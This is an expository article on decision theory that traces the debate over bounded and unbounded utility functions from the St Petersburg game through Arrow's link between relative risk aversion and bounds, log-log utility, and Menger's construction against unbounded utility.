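# Bounded and unbounded utility functions, and where logarithmic utility stands

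## Utility, expected utility and what a bound means

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice. Someone who follows expected utility theory ranks risky options by the average of those numbers, weighting each outcome by its probability. Economists use utility functions to study insurance and investment, and moral philosophers use them to compare acts whose results are uncertain. A utility function is bounded if all its numbers lie between a finite floor and a finite ceiling, and unbounded if it lacks either one. The dispute over whether a reasonable person's utilities are bounded began with a coin-tossing game about three centuries ago, and it still divides mathematicians, economists and philosophers.

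### The St Petersburg game

In this literature, a gamble is a set of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one; "lottery" and "prospect" mean the same thing. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its money prizes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. Early writers on probability treated this figure as the fair price of a gamble.

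The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli found a case in which the rule seems to break down. He put it to a colleague, Pierre Rémond de Montmort, in a letter of 9 September 1713, which opens the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). His version used a die. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728, and the game has kept that form. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss number n, the player receives 2^n dollars: $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third. The probability of stopping at toss n is 1/2^n, so the expected value is

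½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

and the sum grows past every finite amount. A player guided by expected value would therefore give up any sum at all for one turn. Yet, as the article *The St. Petersburg Paradox* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same player has three chances in four of winning no more than $4. Cramer and Nicolas Bernoulli, whose prizes were half as large, agreed that nobody of good sense would pay even 20 coins.

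### Cramer's root and Bernoulli's logarithm

Cramer argued that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. He tried two ways of expressing this numerically.

In one proposal, Cramer supposed that any sum above 2^24 coins, about 16.8 million, would please him no more than 2^24 coins would. With prizes of 2^n dollars and the same cap, each of the first 24 tosses adds $1 to the average and all later tosses together add another $1, so the game is worth $25. (Cramer's smaller prizes gave him 13 coins.) This is an early bounded utility function. Cramer was not satisfied with it because he thought 100 million gave more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much.

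So in a postscript he let the value of money grow with its square root. Take a player whose whole wealth will be the prize. The expected utility of the game is

½√2 + ¼√4 + ⅛√8 + … = 1/(√2 − 1) ≈ 2.41.

That figure is in units of utility. The sure sum with a square root of 2.41 is about $5.83. Economists call this sum the certainty equivalent of the gamble, because receiving it is exactly as good as playing. Cramer's own figure was 2.9 coins, half as much because his prizes were half as large.

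Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, reached a similar answer without knowing of Cramer's. His essay appeared in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, from which the game takes its name. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, as the English translation of 1954 has it, Bernoulli began from an assumption about small gains: the benefit of a little more wealth is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. A ducat does half as much good to someone with 2,000 ducats as to someone with 1,000. In symbols, if x is wealth and b a constant, the benefit dy of a small gain dx is b·dx/x. Adding up these small benefits gives the logarithm. For the player who owns nothing but the prize, the expected utility is

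½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = ln 2 × (½ + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 2 ln 2 = ln 4,

and the certainty equivalent is exactly $4.

| Utility of $x | Expected utility of the game | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| x (money itself) | infinite | none |
| x, capped at 2^24 | 25 | $25 |
| √x | about 2.41 | about $5.83 |
| ln x | about 1.39 | $4 |

The logarithm implies more caution than the square root, the other uncapped rule. Its relative risk aversion, which measures reluctance to gamble a given share of one's wealth, is 1, against ½ for the root. It also makes the game's value depend on what the player already owns, which Cramer had left out. With Bernoulli's figures converted to prizes of 2^n dollars, the game is worth about $6 to someone with $20 and about $12 to someone with $2,000. Bernoulli applied the same rule to ordinary business. A merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, five ships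 in a hundred sink on the route, and insurance costs 800 rubles. Under the logarithmic rule, the insurance is worth buying for anyone whose other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, even though the average loss is only 500 rubles.

Neither man persuaded Nicolas. He told Cramer that people turn the game down because they treat a very small chance of winning as no chance, whatever the prize. He admitted that he could not say where "very small" begins, or why a probability of 1/100 should count for nothing if 1/99 counts for something. Cramer fairly replied, in a letter of September 1728, that he could ask himself how much wealth would be enough for him, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero. In 1732 Nicolas objected to Daniel that his theory, though most ingenious, answered a different question. Nicolas had wanted to know what price would be just between two players,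 regardless of how much pleasure either would take in the money.

A weakness that matters more for the question of bounds is that the root and the logarithm both grow without limit, though slowly. As Karl Menger observed in 1934, a game whose prizes grow fast enough therefore makes the expected utility infinite again. Of the three answers, only the cap keeps expected utility finite for every choice of prizes.

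### What the numbers mean

Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both assumed that money does people a measurable amount of good, and averaged the amounts. By the early twentieth century, many economists doubted that anyone could measure this. Preferences seemed to show only which of two things a person likes more, not how much more. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* how to derive numbers from preferences alone, provided that people have preferences among gambles as well as among things.

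Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the example of a person who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk. This person can have either a cup of coffee or a glass that holds tea with probability p and milk otherwise. The person prefers the glass if p is close to one and the coffee if p is close to zero, and likes the two equally at some value in between, say 0.6. If milk has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, coffee must have utility 0.6, because that is the expected utility of the glass when p is 0.6. They proved that if someone's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, such numbers exist for every outcome, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

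The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying every number by ten and adding ten gives milk, coffee and tea utilities of 10, 16 and 20, and every choice stays the same. Coffee still matches a 0.6 chance of tea and a 0.4 chance of milk, for example: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but the choice between them makes no physical difference. "Twice the utility" therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero. Ratios of differences are meaningful, however, because they are the same on either scale. Coffee is always six tenths of the way from milk to tea.

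Rescaling of this kind can change the height of a bound, which is therefore arbitrary, but it can never create or remove one. Whether a bound exists is a fact about a person's choices among gambles. For example, ln x, which has no upper bound, and x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1, rank sure sums of money identically, since both always rank more money higher. But they value gambles differently. Suppose a coin toss pays either $1 or $100, and the prize is again all the player will own. The gamble is worth the same as a sure $10 under ln x, but only about $2.92 under x/(1 + x).

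### Choice and goodness

In its modern sense, utility represents what someone would choose. In the older sense that Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli had in mind, it means how well off a person is, how good a life is or, in ethics, how good a whole world is. Philosophers still disagree about how the two senses are related. Some hold that a utility function represents something real, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness. Others, including many economists, see it as only a convenient way to summarise preferences.

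Suppose a health official believes that every happy life adds the same amount of good to the world, so that two million such lives are twice as good as one million. She can save one million people for certain, or toss a coin and save either 2.1 million or nobody. The coin toss does more good on average, but she may well take the sure million anyway. If she does, and her choices are consistent, the utility function that describes them flattens out as the number of lives grows, even though goodness, as she measures it, rises in proportion to that number. The utility function could even level off below a ceiling while goodness rises without limit.

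Even if there is no limit to how good a world can be, it therefore does not follow that utility is unbounded. The argument also needs the premise that a given amount of extra good should count equally in a gamble however much good there already is, or at least that its weight should not shrink too fast. Some moral theories include this premise. In expected total utilitarianism, the utility of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, so utility is unbounded if any number of happy people could exist. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, notes that utility would still be unbounded if it grew only with the square root of the number of happy lives. A defender of bounds can accept that goodness has no limit and reject the premise about gambles. But then the official whose utility is already near its upper bound will risk next to nothing to save vast numbers of further people, which is many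 critics' entire objection to bounds.

### Bounded, unbounded and infinite

A utility function is bounded above if there is a finite number that no outcome's utility exceeds. Cramer's capped function is bounded above because its utility never exceeds 2^24. A function is bounded below if there is a finite number that no outcome's utility falls below. Root utility is bounded below by zero but unbounded above. Logarithmic utility on positive wealth is unbounded in both directions, because ln x rises past any number as x grows and falls past any negative number as x shrinks towards zero. When authors say only that utility is "unbounded", they usually mean unbounded above.

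An upper bound on utility limits how far the size of a prize can make up for a small chance of winning it. Suppose the status quo has utility 0, a sure benefit has utility 1, and the best conceivable outcome has utility of at most 1,000. Then no prize, however large, can make a gamble better than the sure benefit if the chance of winning is below one in a thousand and losing leaves the status quo. If utility has no upper bound, then for any chance above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

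Infinite utility is a stronger idea than unbounded utility, and confusing the two has caused a lot of trouble. An outcome has infinite utility if any chance of it, however small, is better than a sure finite benefit. The usual example is eternal life with God in Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slight probability of God's existence makes it prudent to believe. Goodsell explains the difference by the order in which the probability and the outcome are chosen. With unbounded utility, someone names a tiny probability first and then looks for an outcome good enough to make up for it. A smaller probability requires a better outcome, but each of these outcomes can have finite utility. With infinite utility, a single outcome is good enough for every probability. The St Petersburg game needs only unbounded utility, because every prize has finite utility and only the sum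 that gives the game's expected utility is infinite.

The distinction bears on one of the conditions behind the 1944 theorem, now usually called continuity, which requires that if one outcome is worse than a second and a third is better, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the second. An infinitely good outcome violates this, because even the smallest chance of it makes the mixture too good. But as long as every option has a finite value, a suitable mixture exists however large the values get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the paradox infers from the infinite case that utility must be bounded, which does not follow. Deriving a bound from continuity also requires gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, such as the St Petersburg game.

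### Finite and infinite gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern mixtures of two options at a time. Repeated mixing can produce a gamble with any finite number of outcomes, and the expected utility of such a gamble is finite as long as each outcome has finite utility, whether or not the utility function is bounded. For example, if the St Petersburg game ends after thirty tails and pays nothing in that case, the top prize is a little over a billion dollars and the expected value is $30.

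If all utilities lie between 0 and 1,000, any average of them does too, so even a gamble with infinitely many outcomes has a finite expected utility. If utilities are unbounded, the sum may be infinite, and a gamble that combines ever larger gains with ever larger losses may have no expected utility. Some theorists would therefore keep unbounded utility and exclude gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that anyone offering the St Petersburg game was a liar, since no bank is indefinitely large. Goodsell answers that the problem remains even if payment is not guaranteed, provided the probability of payment falls slowly enough as the debt rises, and that Jeffrey gave no reason to think it would fall faster. This seems right, though it leaves open whether anyone in fact faces such a gamble.

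Three positions have emerged. The first, held by the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statistician Leonard Savage among others, is that a rational person's utility must be bounded, because unbounded utility leads to the St Petersburg paradox and violates principles that any rational chooser should accept. The second is that utility may be unbounded, or must be, because however many lives are saved, saving as many again would still matter considerably. On this view, decision theory must be revised to allow this. The third is that whether utility is bounded hardly matters at the stakes people actually face. The natural logarithm of a quadrillion dollars is only about 34.5, so a person with logarithmic utility will behave much as if it had a ceiling, at least while nobody's wealth comes too close to zero.

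## Log, root and iterated-log utility: curvature, risk attitude and bounds

The shape of a utility function determines how cautious a person is about an ordinary bet and whether the function has a ceiling or a floor at the extremes of wealth. In 1965 Kenneth Arrow connected these two properties through a measure of curvature called relative risk aversion. The logarithm lies exactly on the dividing line for this measure. From here on, x is a person's total wealth in dollars after the gamble, and it is positive unless stated otherwise.

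### Why a concave curve makes its owner cautious

Suppose someone with $100 and root utility can bet $50 on a fair coin toss. They would end up with $150 or $50, so their average wealth would stay at $100. Their utility is now √100 = 10. A win would raise it by about 2.25 and a loss would lower it by about 2.93, so the bet has an expected utility of about 9.66. This is less than 10, so they refuse the bet.

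This is because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, which makes the curve concave. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* illustrates this with a straight line drawn between the points of the curve at $50 and $150. Every gamble between those two sums has an expected utility on the line, directly above the gamble's average payout. The curve lies above the line between those points, so receiving the average for certain is always better than gambling for it. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, proves the same for gambles with any number of outcomes.

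The argument also runs backwards. Arrow's definition of a risk averter, as Jargalsaikhan (2010) restates it in *The measure of risk aversion*, is someone who starts from certainty and will not take a fair bet. Refusing an even chance of winning or losing h means that

u(x) > ½u(x − h) + ½u(x + h), and so u(x) − u(x − h) > u(x + h) − u(x).

The lower h dollars are worth more than the upper h dollars. If this holds at every level of wealth and for every stake, the curve is concave throughout.

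Expected utility theory does not require utility to be concave. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed in 1948 that the utility curve is concave at low incomes, convex in the middle and concave again at high incomes, which would explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets. Harry Markowitz objected that the very rich would then never accept a fair bet, although rich people do gamble in casinos. He suggested that people attach utility to changes in their income rather than to its level.

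Arrow argued from boundedness that risk aversion must nevertheless be the rule. If utility can only range from 0 to 1,000, the stretches of wealth on which an extra dollar adds at least one unit of utility cannot total more than $1,000, and those on which it adds at least a hundredth of a unit cannot total more than $100,000. The value of an extra dollar must therefore become small almost everywhere as wealth grows. It could still rise over some stretches, so the argument does not strictly prove that risk aversion is the rule. Concavity does not imply a bound, since root utility is concave everywhere and has no upper limit.

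Concavity can even rule out a lower bound. An increasing concave utility function never rises above its tangents, and an upward-sloping tangent falls without limit as wealth x decreases. If debts could grow without limit, so that x could take any negative value, the utility of anyone averse to every risk would therefore have no lower bound. The functions that follow can have lower bounds only because wealth stops at zero.

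### Absolute and relative risk aversion

The second derivative u'' measures how sharply a utility curve bends, but it can't measure caution, because multiplying the utility function by ten multiplies u'' by ten without changing any choice. Arrow and the statistician John Pratt solved this problem in the mid-1960s by dividing u'' by the slope u', which grows by the same factor.

The ratio comes out of a simple question about price. Someone with wealth w faces a small gamble ε whose average is zero and whose variance is σ². What is the most, a, that this person would pay to be rid of it? Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, gives a short derivation. At the right price the two options are equally good:

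E[u(w + ε)] = u(w − a).

For small gambles the left side is approximately u(w) + ½σ²u''(w), because the term in u' averages out to zero. The right side is approximately u(w) − a·u'(w). Equating the two gives

a ≈ ½σ² × (−u''(w)/u'(w)).

The factor −u''/u' is absolute risk aversion. The payment a is the risk premium, the difference between a gamble's average payout and its certainty equivalent.

If the person gambles a share of wealth instead of a fixed sum, and a is also a share, the same steps give a ≈ ½σ² × (−w·u''(w)/u'(w)). The factor in parentheses is relative risk aversion. It has no units, so it is the same whether wealth is measured in dollars, cents or rubles. Suppose a person with $100,000 faces an even chance of gaining or losing 10%. The variance of the share, σ², is 0.01, so with a relative risk aversion of 1 they would pay about 0.5% of their wealth, or $500, to avoid the gamble.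 With a relative risk aversion of 2, they would pay about $1,000.

Arrow approached the measure through odds. Let p be the chance of winning at which a person is just willing to bet a small share n of all wealth. A risk averter wants better than even odds, and Jargalsaikhan's restatement gives

p ≈ ½ + (n/4) × relative risk aversion.

An even-money bet of 10% of wealth is worth taking only if the chance of winning exceeds about 51.25% under root utility, 52.5% under log utility and 55% under −1/x.

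These approximations concern small gambles at one level of wealth, but Pratt proved a stronger result for gambles of any size. If one person's absolute risk aversion is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth, the first person's certainty equivalent is at least as low for every gamble. Crawford shows that the first person's utility function is then a concave function of the second's. For example, the logarithm is a concave function of the square root, because ln x = 2 ln √x, so logarithmic utility implies more caution than square-root utility for any gamble.

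### The power family and the iterated logarithm

Economists most often work with functions whose relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. Toda finds them by setting −x·u''/u' equal to a constant γ and integrating. The slope must be proportional to x^(−γ), and a second integration gives

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) if γ is not 1, and u(x) = ln x if γ is 1.

Setting γ to 0 gives money itself, ½ gives twice the square root, which leads to the same choices as the root, and 2 gives −1/x. This last function is always negative but rises with wealth, so −1/100 is better than −1/50. Subtracting the constant 1/(1 − γ) from the general formula changes no choice, and the result approaches ln x as γ approaches 1, which places the logarithm between the root and −1/x.

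Log-log utility, ln(ln x), lies outside the family. It exists only for x above 1, since ln x must be positive before anyone can take its logarithm. Its slope is 1/(x ln x), its second derivative is −(1 + ln x)/(x ln x)², and so its relative risk aversion is

x × (1 + ln x)/(x ln x)² × x ln x = (1 + ln x)/ln x = 1 + 1/ln x.

The iterated-log utility function ln(ln w) has relative risk aversion 1 + 1/ln w, where w is wealth in dollars. This exceeds 1 wherever the function is defined (w > $1) and falls as wealth grows. It is about 2.44 at $2, 1.22 at $100 and 1.07 at $1 million.

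One gamble shows how the five differ. A fair coin will leave a person with either $50 or $200.

- Under linear utility the gamble is worth its average, $125.
- Under root utility, the average of √50 and √200 is about 10.61, the square root of $112.50.
- Under log utility, averaging the logarithms amounts to taking the square root of 50 × 200, which gives $100.
- Under log-log utility, the logarithm of the certainty equivalent is the square root of ln 50 × ln 200, or about 4.553, which gives about $94.90.
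- Under −1/x, the average of −1/50 and −1/200 is −1/80, which gives $80.

The risk premiums are therefore $0, $12.50, $25, about $30.10 and $45. For the logarithm, the small-gamble formula gives $22.50 at the average of $125, which is fairly close to the exact $25 given that the larger prize is four times the smaller.

| Utility | Relative risk aversion | Worth of an even chance of $50 or $200 | Floor | Ceiling |
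|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | $125 | 0 | none |
| √x | ½ | $112.50 | 0 | none |
| ln x | 1 | $100 | none | none |
| ln(ln x), x above 1 | 1 + 1/ln x | about $94.90 | none | none |
| −1/x | 2 | $80 | none | 0 |

If both prizes are a hundred times larger, the four power functions value the gamble at a hundred times as much. Log-log utility values it at about $9,742, which is proportionally closer to the logarithm's $10,000 than before, because aversion to proportional risks declines with wealth under log-log utility. Recording the original sums in cents also multiplies them by a hundred, so the certainty equivalent of the same gamble rises from $94.90 to about $97.42. Anyone who proposes log-log utility therefore has to specify the unit, which fixes the level of wealth at which the function falls without bound. The power family avoids this problem. With the logarithm, for example, a change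 of unit only adds a constant.

### Ceilings and floors

Log utility is unbounded above and below on positive wealth, so calling it "bounded above but unbounded below" is wrong unless wealth itself has a maximum. If nobody can own more than K dollars, log utility never exceeds ln K. The same cap limits root utility to √K and linear utility to K, so the upper bound comes from the cap on wealth rather than from the logarithm.

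Power utilities with relative risk aversion above 1 are bounded above but unbounded below, even with no cap on wealth. For example, under −1/x, utility approaches 0 but never reaches it as wealth grows, and it falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

The ceiling affects choices even at modest stakes. Suppose a person owns $100, and a coin toss will leave $50 on tails. For the toss to be acceptable, heads must leave at least $150 under linear utility, about $167 under the root, $200 under the logarithm and about $226 under log-log. Under −1/x no sum is enough, because tails would lower utility from −1/100 to −1/50, and even if heads could raise it to the ceiling of 0, the average would only return to −1/100. The floor of the root function matters when tails means losing everything. Under the root, the same person would accept the toss if heads left more than $400, whereas under the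 logarithm no sum would be enough.

Log utility is unbounded but grows very slowly. Multiplying wealth by e, about 2.72, adds one unit at any starting level. Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, puts the world's total wealth at around $10^15, where log utility is about 34.5. A utility of 100 would take about $2.7 × 10^43. Log-log utility is only about 3.5 at $10^15. Gaining one more unit would require raising that wealth to the power e, to about $10^41, and a utility of 10 would take about $10^9,566.

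A slow-growing utility function can give some versions of the St Petersburg game a finite expected utility, but repeated logarithms never do this for all versions. Suppose the prize for first getting heads on toss n is e^(2^n) dollars, or about $7.39, $54.60, $2,981, $8.9 million and so on. The logarithm of the prize is 2^n, the same as the prize in the original game, so expected log utility is infinite. Under log-log utility the prizes are worth n ln 2, the expected utility is 2 ln 2, and the game is worth $54.60. But prizes of e^(e^(2^n)) make expected log-log utility infinite too. A third logarithm would make it finite, and another exponential in the prizes would make it infinite again. This can continue indefinitely because the utility function is still unbounded above after any number of logarithms.

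Unlike ln x, the function ln(1 + x) is bounded below on non-negative wealth, because it equals 0 at zero wealth, but it still has no upper bound. It is one of the functions ln(x + b), which Toda derives as part of a wider family. Its relative risk aversion is x/(1 + x), which rises from 0 towards 1 as wealth grows. For ordinary sums it is close to ln x. The certainty equivalent of an even chance of $50 or $200 is $100.25 under ln(1 + x) and $100 under ln x.

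The extra dollar can stand for wealth that a person cannot gamble away, such as a guaranteed pension. If the pension is worth b and all other wealth is x, log utility over the total is ln(x + b), which has a floor of ln b. So whether log utility has a floor in practice depends on what counts as wealth. Measured relative risk aversion depends on this too. It is exactly 1 with respect to total wealth, but x/(x + b), which is below 1, with respect to x. Meyer and Meyer (2006), in *Measuring Risk Aversion*, attribute much of the wide spread in published estimates to differences of this kind.

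### Arrow's link between bounds and relative risk aversion

Pratt showed that a person's risk aversion at every level of wealth determines their utility function, apart from the arbitrary choice of zero and unit. That choice doesn't affect whether the function is bounded, so relative risk aversion determines whether it is. Relative risk aversion at wealth x is defined as R(x) = −x u''(x)/u'(x), so the derivative of ln u'(x) is u''(x)/u'(x) = −R(x)/x.

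Suppose that R(x) is never above 1 once wealth exceeds some level k. Then ln u' falls no faster than ln x rises. Integrating from k up to x gives

ln u'(x) − ln u'(k) ≥ −(ln x − ln k), and so u'(x) ≥ C/x, where C = k·u'(k).

Each further dollar is worth at least C/x. Adding up these amounts by a second integration gives

u(x) ≥ u(k) + C(ln x − ln k).

The right side grows without limit, so the utility function is unbounded above. The proof compares the function with the logarithm. A function that is no more risk-averse than the logarithm at large wealth must grow at least as fast as some positive multiple of it.

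The lower end works in the same way. Suppose that R(x) is never below 1 when wealth is less than k. Integrating from x up to k gives u'(x) ≥ C/x again, now for small x, and therefore

u(x) ≤ u(k) − C(ln k − ln x).

As x approaches zero the right side falls without limit, so there is no floor.

The logarithm has R equal to 1 everywhere, which is exactly at the threshold for meeting both conditions, so it has neither an upper nor a lower bound. Every other member of the power family has exactly one bound, which is a lower bound if γ is below 1 and an upper bound if γ is above 1. No utility function with constant relative risk aversion is therefore bounded both above and below.

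A utility function bounded both above and below must have relative risk aversion above 1 at some arbitrarily large levels of wealth, and below 1 at some levels arbitrarily close to zero. In simple examples, relative risk aversion rises from below 1 to above 1 as wealth grows. For x/(1 + x), which lies between 0 and 1, it is 2x/(1 + x), which starts near 0, passes 1 when wealth is $1, and approaches 2. For 1 − e^(−x), which has the same bounds, it is x.

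Arrow used this result to support the hypothesis that people's relative risk aversion rises with wealth, while their absolute risk aversion falls. A richer person would then put more money into risky assets, but a smaller share of their wealth. Half a century later, in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, Arrow and Priebsch (2014) again tied rising relative risk aversion to utility that is bounded above and below, and proposed several such functions for climate economics.

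The theorem is weaker than the hypothesis that relative risk aversion rises with wealth. It requires relative risk aversion to be below 1 somewhere near the bottom of the wealth range and above 1 somewhere near the top, but relative risk aversion may rise and fall any number of times in between, as Arrow acknowledged. The theorem also assumes that utility is bounded, which Arrow believed on other grounds. Without that assumption, it gives no reason to expect relative risk aversion to rise. How relative risk aversion actually varies is an empirical question, and *Bounding risk aversion* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2026) proposes a way to set limits on it from a person's observed choices without assuming a particular formula for utility.

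### Why exceeding 1 is not always enough

Arrow's theorem says that without relative risk aversion above 1 at large wealth there can be no ceiling. It is natural to suppose that relative risk aversion above 1 is also sufficient. Suen (2009), in *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, states this as a proposition: if relative risk aversion is greater than 1 at every sufficiently high level, utility is bounded above. ("CRRA" stands for constant relative risk aversion.)

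Log-log utility shows that the proposition is false, because it is unbounded even though its relative risk aversion, 1 + 1/ln x, is above 1 at every level. Suen's proof assumes that if R(x) always exceeds 1, it must always exceed some fixed number b greater than 1. If it did, the slope would shrink at least as fast as x^(−b), the total of all further gains would be finite, and utility would be bounded. But no such b exists when the excess over 1 approaches zero, as 1/ln x does when x grows.

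What matters is how fast the excess dwindles. Suppose that R(x) = 1 + c/ln x for some positive constant c. Integrating as before shows that the slope u' is proportional to

1/(x (ln x)^c).

Suppose marginal utility is 1/(x(ln x)^c) for x > 1. Substituting s = ln x turns its integral into the integral of 1/s^c, which stays finite as s goes to infinity if c is greater than 1 and is infinite otherwise. Log-log utility is the case c = 1, so it is unbounded above. When c is 2, the utility function is −1/ln x, which stays below 0. Relative risk aversion tends to 1 in both cases, so a limit of exactly 1 does not determine whether utility is bounded above. The case c = 2 contradicts a second statement in Suen's paper, that a limit of 1 rules out an upper bound. Jargalsaikhan's version of Arrow's theorem is unaffected, because it excludes only limits below 1.

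The function ln(ln x) is unbounded above, while −1/ln x is bounded above by 0, yet they imply almost the same risk aversion at high wealth. At 10^15 dollars, relative risk aversion is about 1.03 under ln(ln x) and about 1.06 under −1/ln x, a difference too small for any study of human choices to detect.

Suen's main construction does not depend on the faulty proposition, and it also concerns floors. Macroeconomists often solve their models by dynamic programming, whose standard proofs assume bounded utility, but the power functions they favor are unbounded. Suen therefore takes a function with relative risk aversion of 1 or more and changes it only below some very low level of consumption. Below that level, relative risk aversion falls to a number less than 1 as consumption approaches zero. The new function has a floor and is identical to the original above that level.

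A cruder splice does the same for log utility at both ends. It keeps ln x between one cent and 10^15 dollars, then switches to a root function below that range and to a version of −1/x above it, both scaled so that the curve has no jump or kink at the joins. The resulting function stays between about −6.6 and about 35.5. It ranks every gamble whose outcomes lie between a cent and the wealth of the world exactly as log utility does. Suen expects such a change near zero to be harmless in most applications, but notes that the gap between the original and altered functions is infinite at zero.

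## The case for bounds from the axioms of expected utility

Capping log utility at a level of wealth above the world's total would not change any choice that people face. The argument that rational people's utility must have an upper bound therefore concerns gambles with much larger prizes. It begins by constructing a St Petersburg game for any utility function without an upper bound. Such games conflict with the axioms from which economists and statisticians derive expected utility.

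### Menger's recipe

Karl Menger, a Viennese mathematician, prepared the argument in 1923 and published it in 1934. Arrow restated it more clearly in 1951. If a utility function has no upper bound, then for every whole number n some prize has a utility of at least 2^n. If the St Petersburg game pays the nth of these prizes when the first heads comes on toss n, each toss adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is infinite. The table gives the prizes for four functions, again assuming that the prize is all the player will own.

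| Utility of $x | Prize for heads on toss n | First three prizes |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2^n | $2, $4, $8 |
| √x | 4^n | $4, $16, $64 |
| ln x | e^(2^n) | $7.39, $54.60, $2,981 |
| ln(ln x) | e^(e^(2^n)) | about $1,618, $5.1 × 10^23, $10^1,295 |

A function that grows more slowly needs larger prizes, but the probabilities stay the same and so does the infinite sum.

The same construction works for losses. The utility function −1/x is bounded above, so no prizes can raise expected utility to infinity. But if a game leaves the player with $1/2^n when the first heads comes on toss n, the utilities are −2, −4, −8 and so on, and the expected utility is minus infinity. Someone with this utility function would rather have a billionth of a cent for certain than play, even though every outcome leaves them with something and half the time they would have 50 cents. Anyone persuaded by Menger's game to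 accept an upper bound on utility has the same reason to accept a lower bound.

### Does the ticket price rescue the logarithm?

The physicist Ole Peters (2011) thinks that Menger made a mathematical mistake by counting the utility of the prizes but forgetting the price of a ticket. In Menger's version of the game, a player with wealth W receives a prize of W·e^(2^n) − W, so a free ticket would multiply their wealth by e^(2^n). The expected gain in log utility is then infinite, and Arrow concluded in his summary that the player would pay any finite amount for a ticket. Peters replies that log utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so paying a price close to W would itself cause a huge loss of utility.

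Peters's argument depends on how Daniel Bernoulli set out the calculation. Bernoulli compared the utility gained from a free ticket with the utility lost in paying for it, as if the two happened separately. If the price is the player's entire wealth, W, both the loss and the gain are infinite, and Peters argues that the loss outweighs the gain. If the game stops after N tosses, the expected utility gain is only N, and a price of W(1 − e^(−N)), which is always less than W, cancels it. In the full game, however, the gain is infinite, while a player who pays any price below W loses only a finite amount of utility. By Bernoulli's method, the ticket is therefore worth buying even at 99.99% of one's wealth.

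Treating the payment separately is a mistake in any case, as Peters himself notes, because the player cares about final wealth after both the price and the prize. Final wealth is W·e^(2^n) − P, where P is the price. The results below are for someone with $100,000 who can borrow to buy the ticket.

| Ticket price | Wealth after heads on toss 1 (chance ½) | Wealth after heads on toss 2 (chance ¼) | Expected log utility |
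|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $738,906 | $5,459,815 | infinite |
| $100,000 | $638,906 | $5,359,815 | infinite |
| $700,000 | $38,906 | $4,759,815 | infinite |
| $738,900 | $5.61 | $4,720,915 | infinite |
| $738,905.61 | nothing | $4,720,909 | undefined |

Under log utility, a player should buy the ticket at any price below e² times their wealth W, or about 7.39W. A player with $100,000 should therefore pay $738,900, despite an even chance of being left with $5.61. The later prizes are so large that subtracting the price barely changes them, so the expected utility stays infinite until the price is high enough that heads on the first toss would mean ruin.

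Peters finds the same cut-off and counts it as a solution, because there is a finite price at which the player should decline. He is right that "any finite amount" was an overstatement. But the cut-off exists only because the logarithm has no lower bound, and it disappears if the ticket is free. Suppose the player is given a ticket and someone offers to buy it. Keeping it has infinite expected utility, while the log utility of W plus any sum of money is finite, so the player will turn down every offer, even a trillion dollars, despite having three chances in four of ending up with less than $5.5 million. Menger's problem therefore still arises in this form, and his conclusion about the logarithm still holds.

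Peters also has a separate reason for wanting to keep the logarithm. If someone bets repeatedly, with stakes and prizes in proportion to their wealth, expected log utility equals the long-run growth rate of their wealth. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) propose evaluating gambles by this growth rate instead of by utility, and report finding no good reason to require utility to be bounded. But the growth rate is also infinite in Menger's game. Peters accepts that the calculation assumes endless repetition, and that such a game would be a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

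### From finite gambles to infinite ones

An infinite expected utility is awkward but not in itself a contradiction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions permit unbounded utility as long as all gambles are finite. If a person also has preferences about Menger's game, unbounded utility conflicts with one of those conditions, continuity.

Suppose the person who gives milk a utility of 0 and coffee 0.6 would rather play Menger's game than have coffee. Continuity requires that they prefer coffee to a gamble that gives some small enough chance of playing the game and milk otherwise. A chance of one in a billion is not small enough. To see this, consider a shortened game that stops after a billion tosses and gives milk if none of them lands heads. It has a finite number of outcomes and an expected utility of one billion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it, with milk otherwise, has an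 expected utility of 1 and is better than coffee. The full game always gives the same prize as the shortened one or a better one, so a one-in-a-billion chance of the full game is also better than coffee. The same argument works for any smaller chance if the shortened game allows enough tosses, so no chance is small enough and continuity fails.

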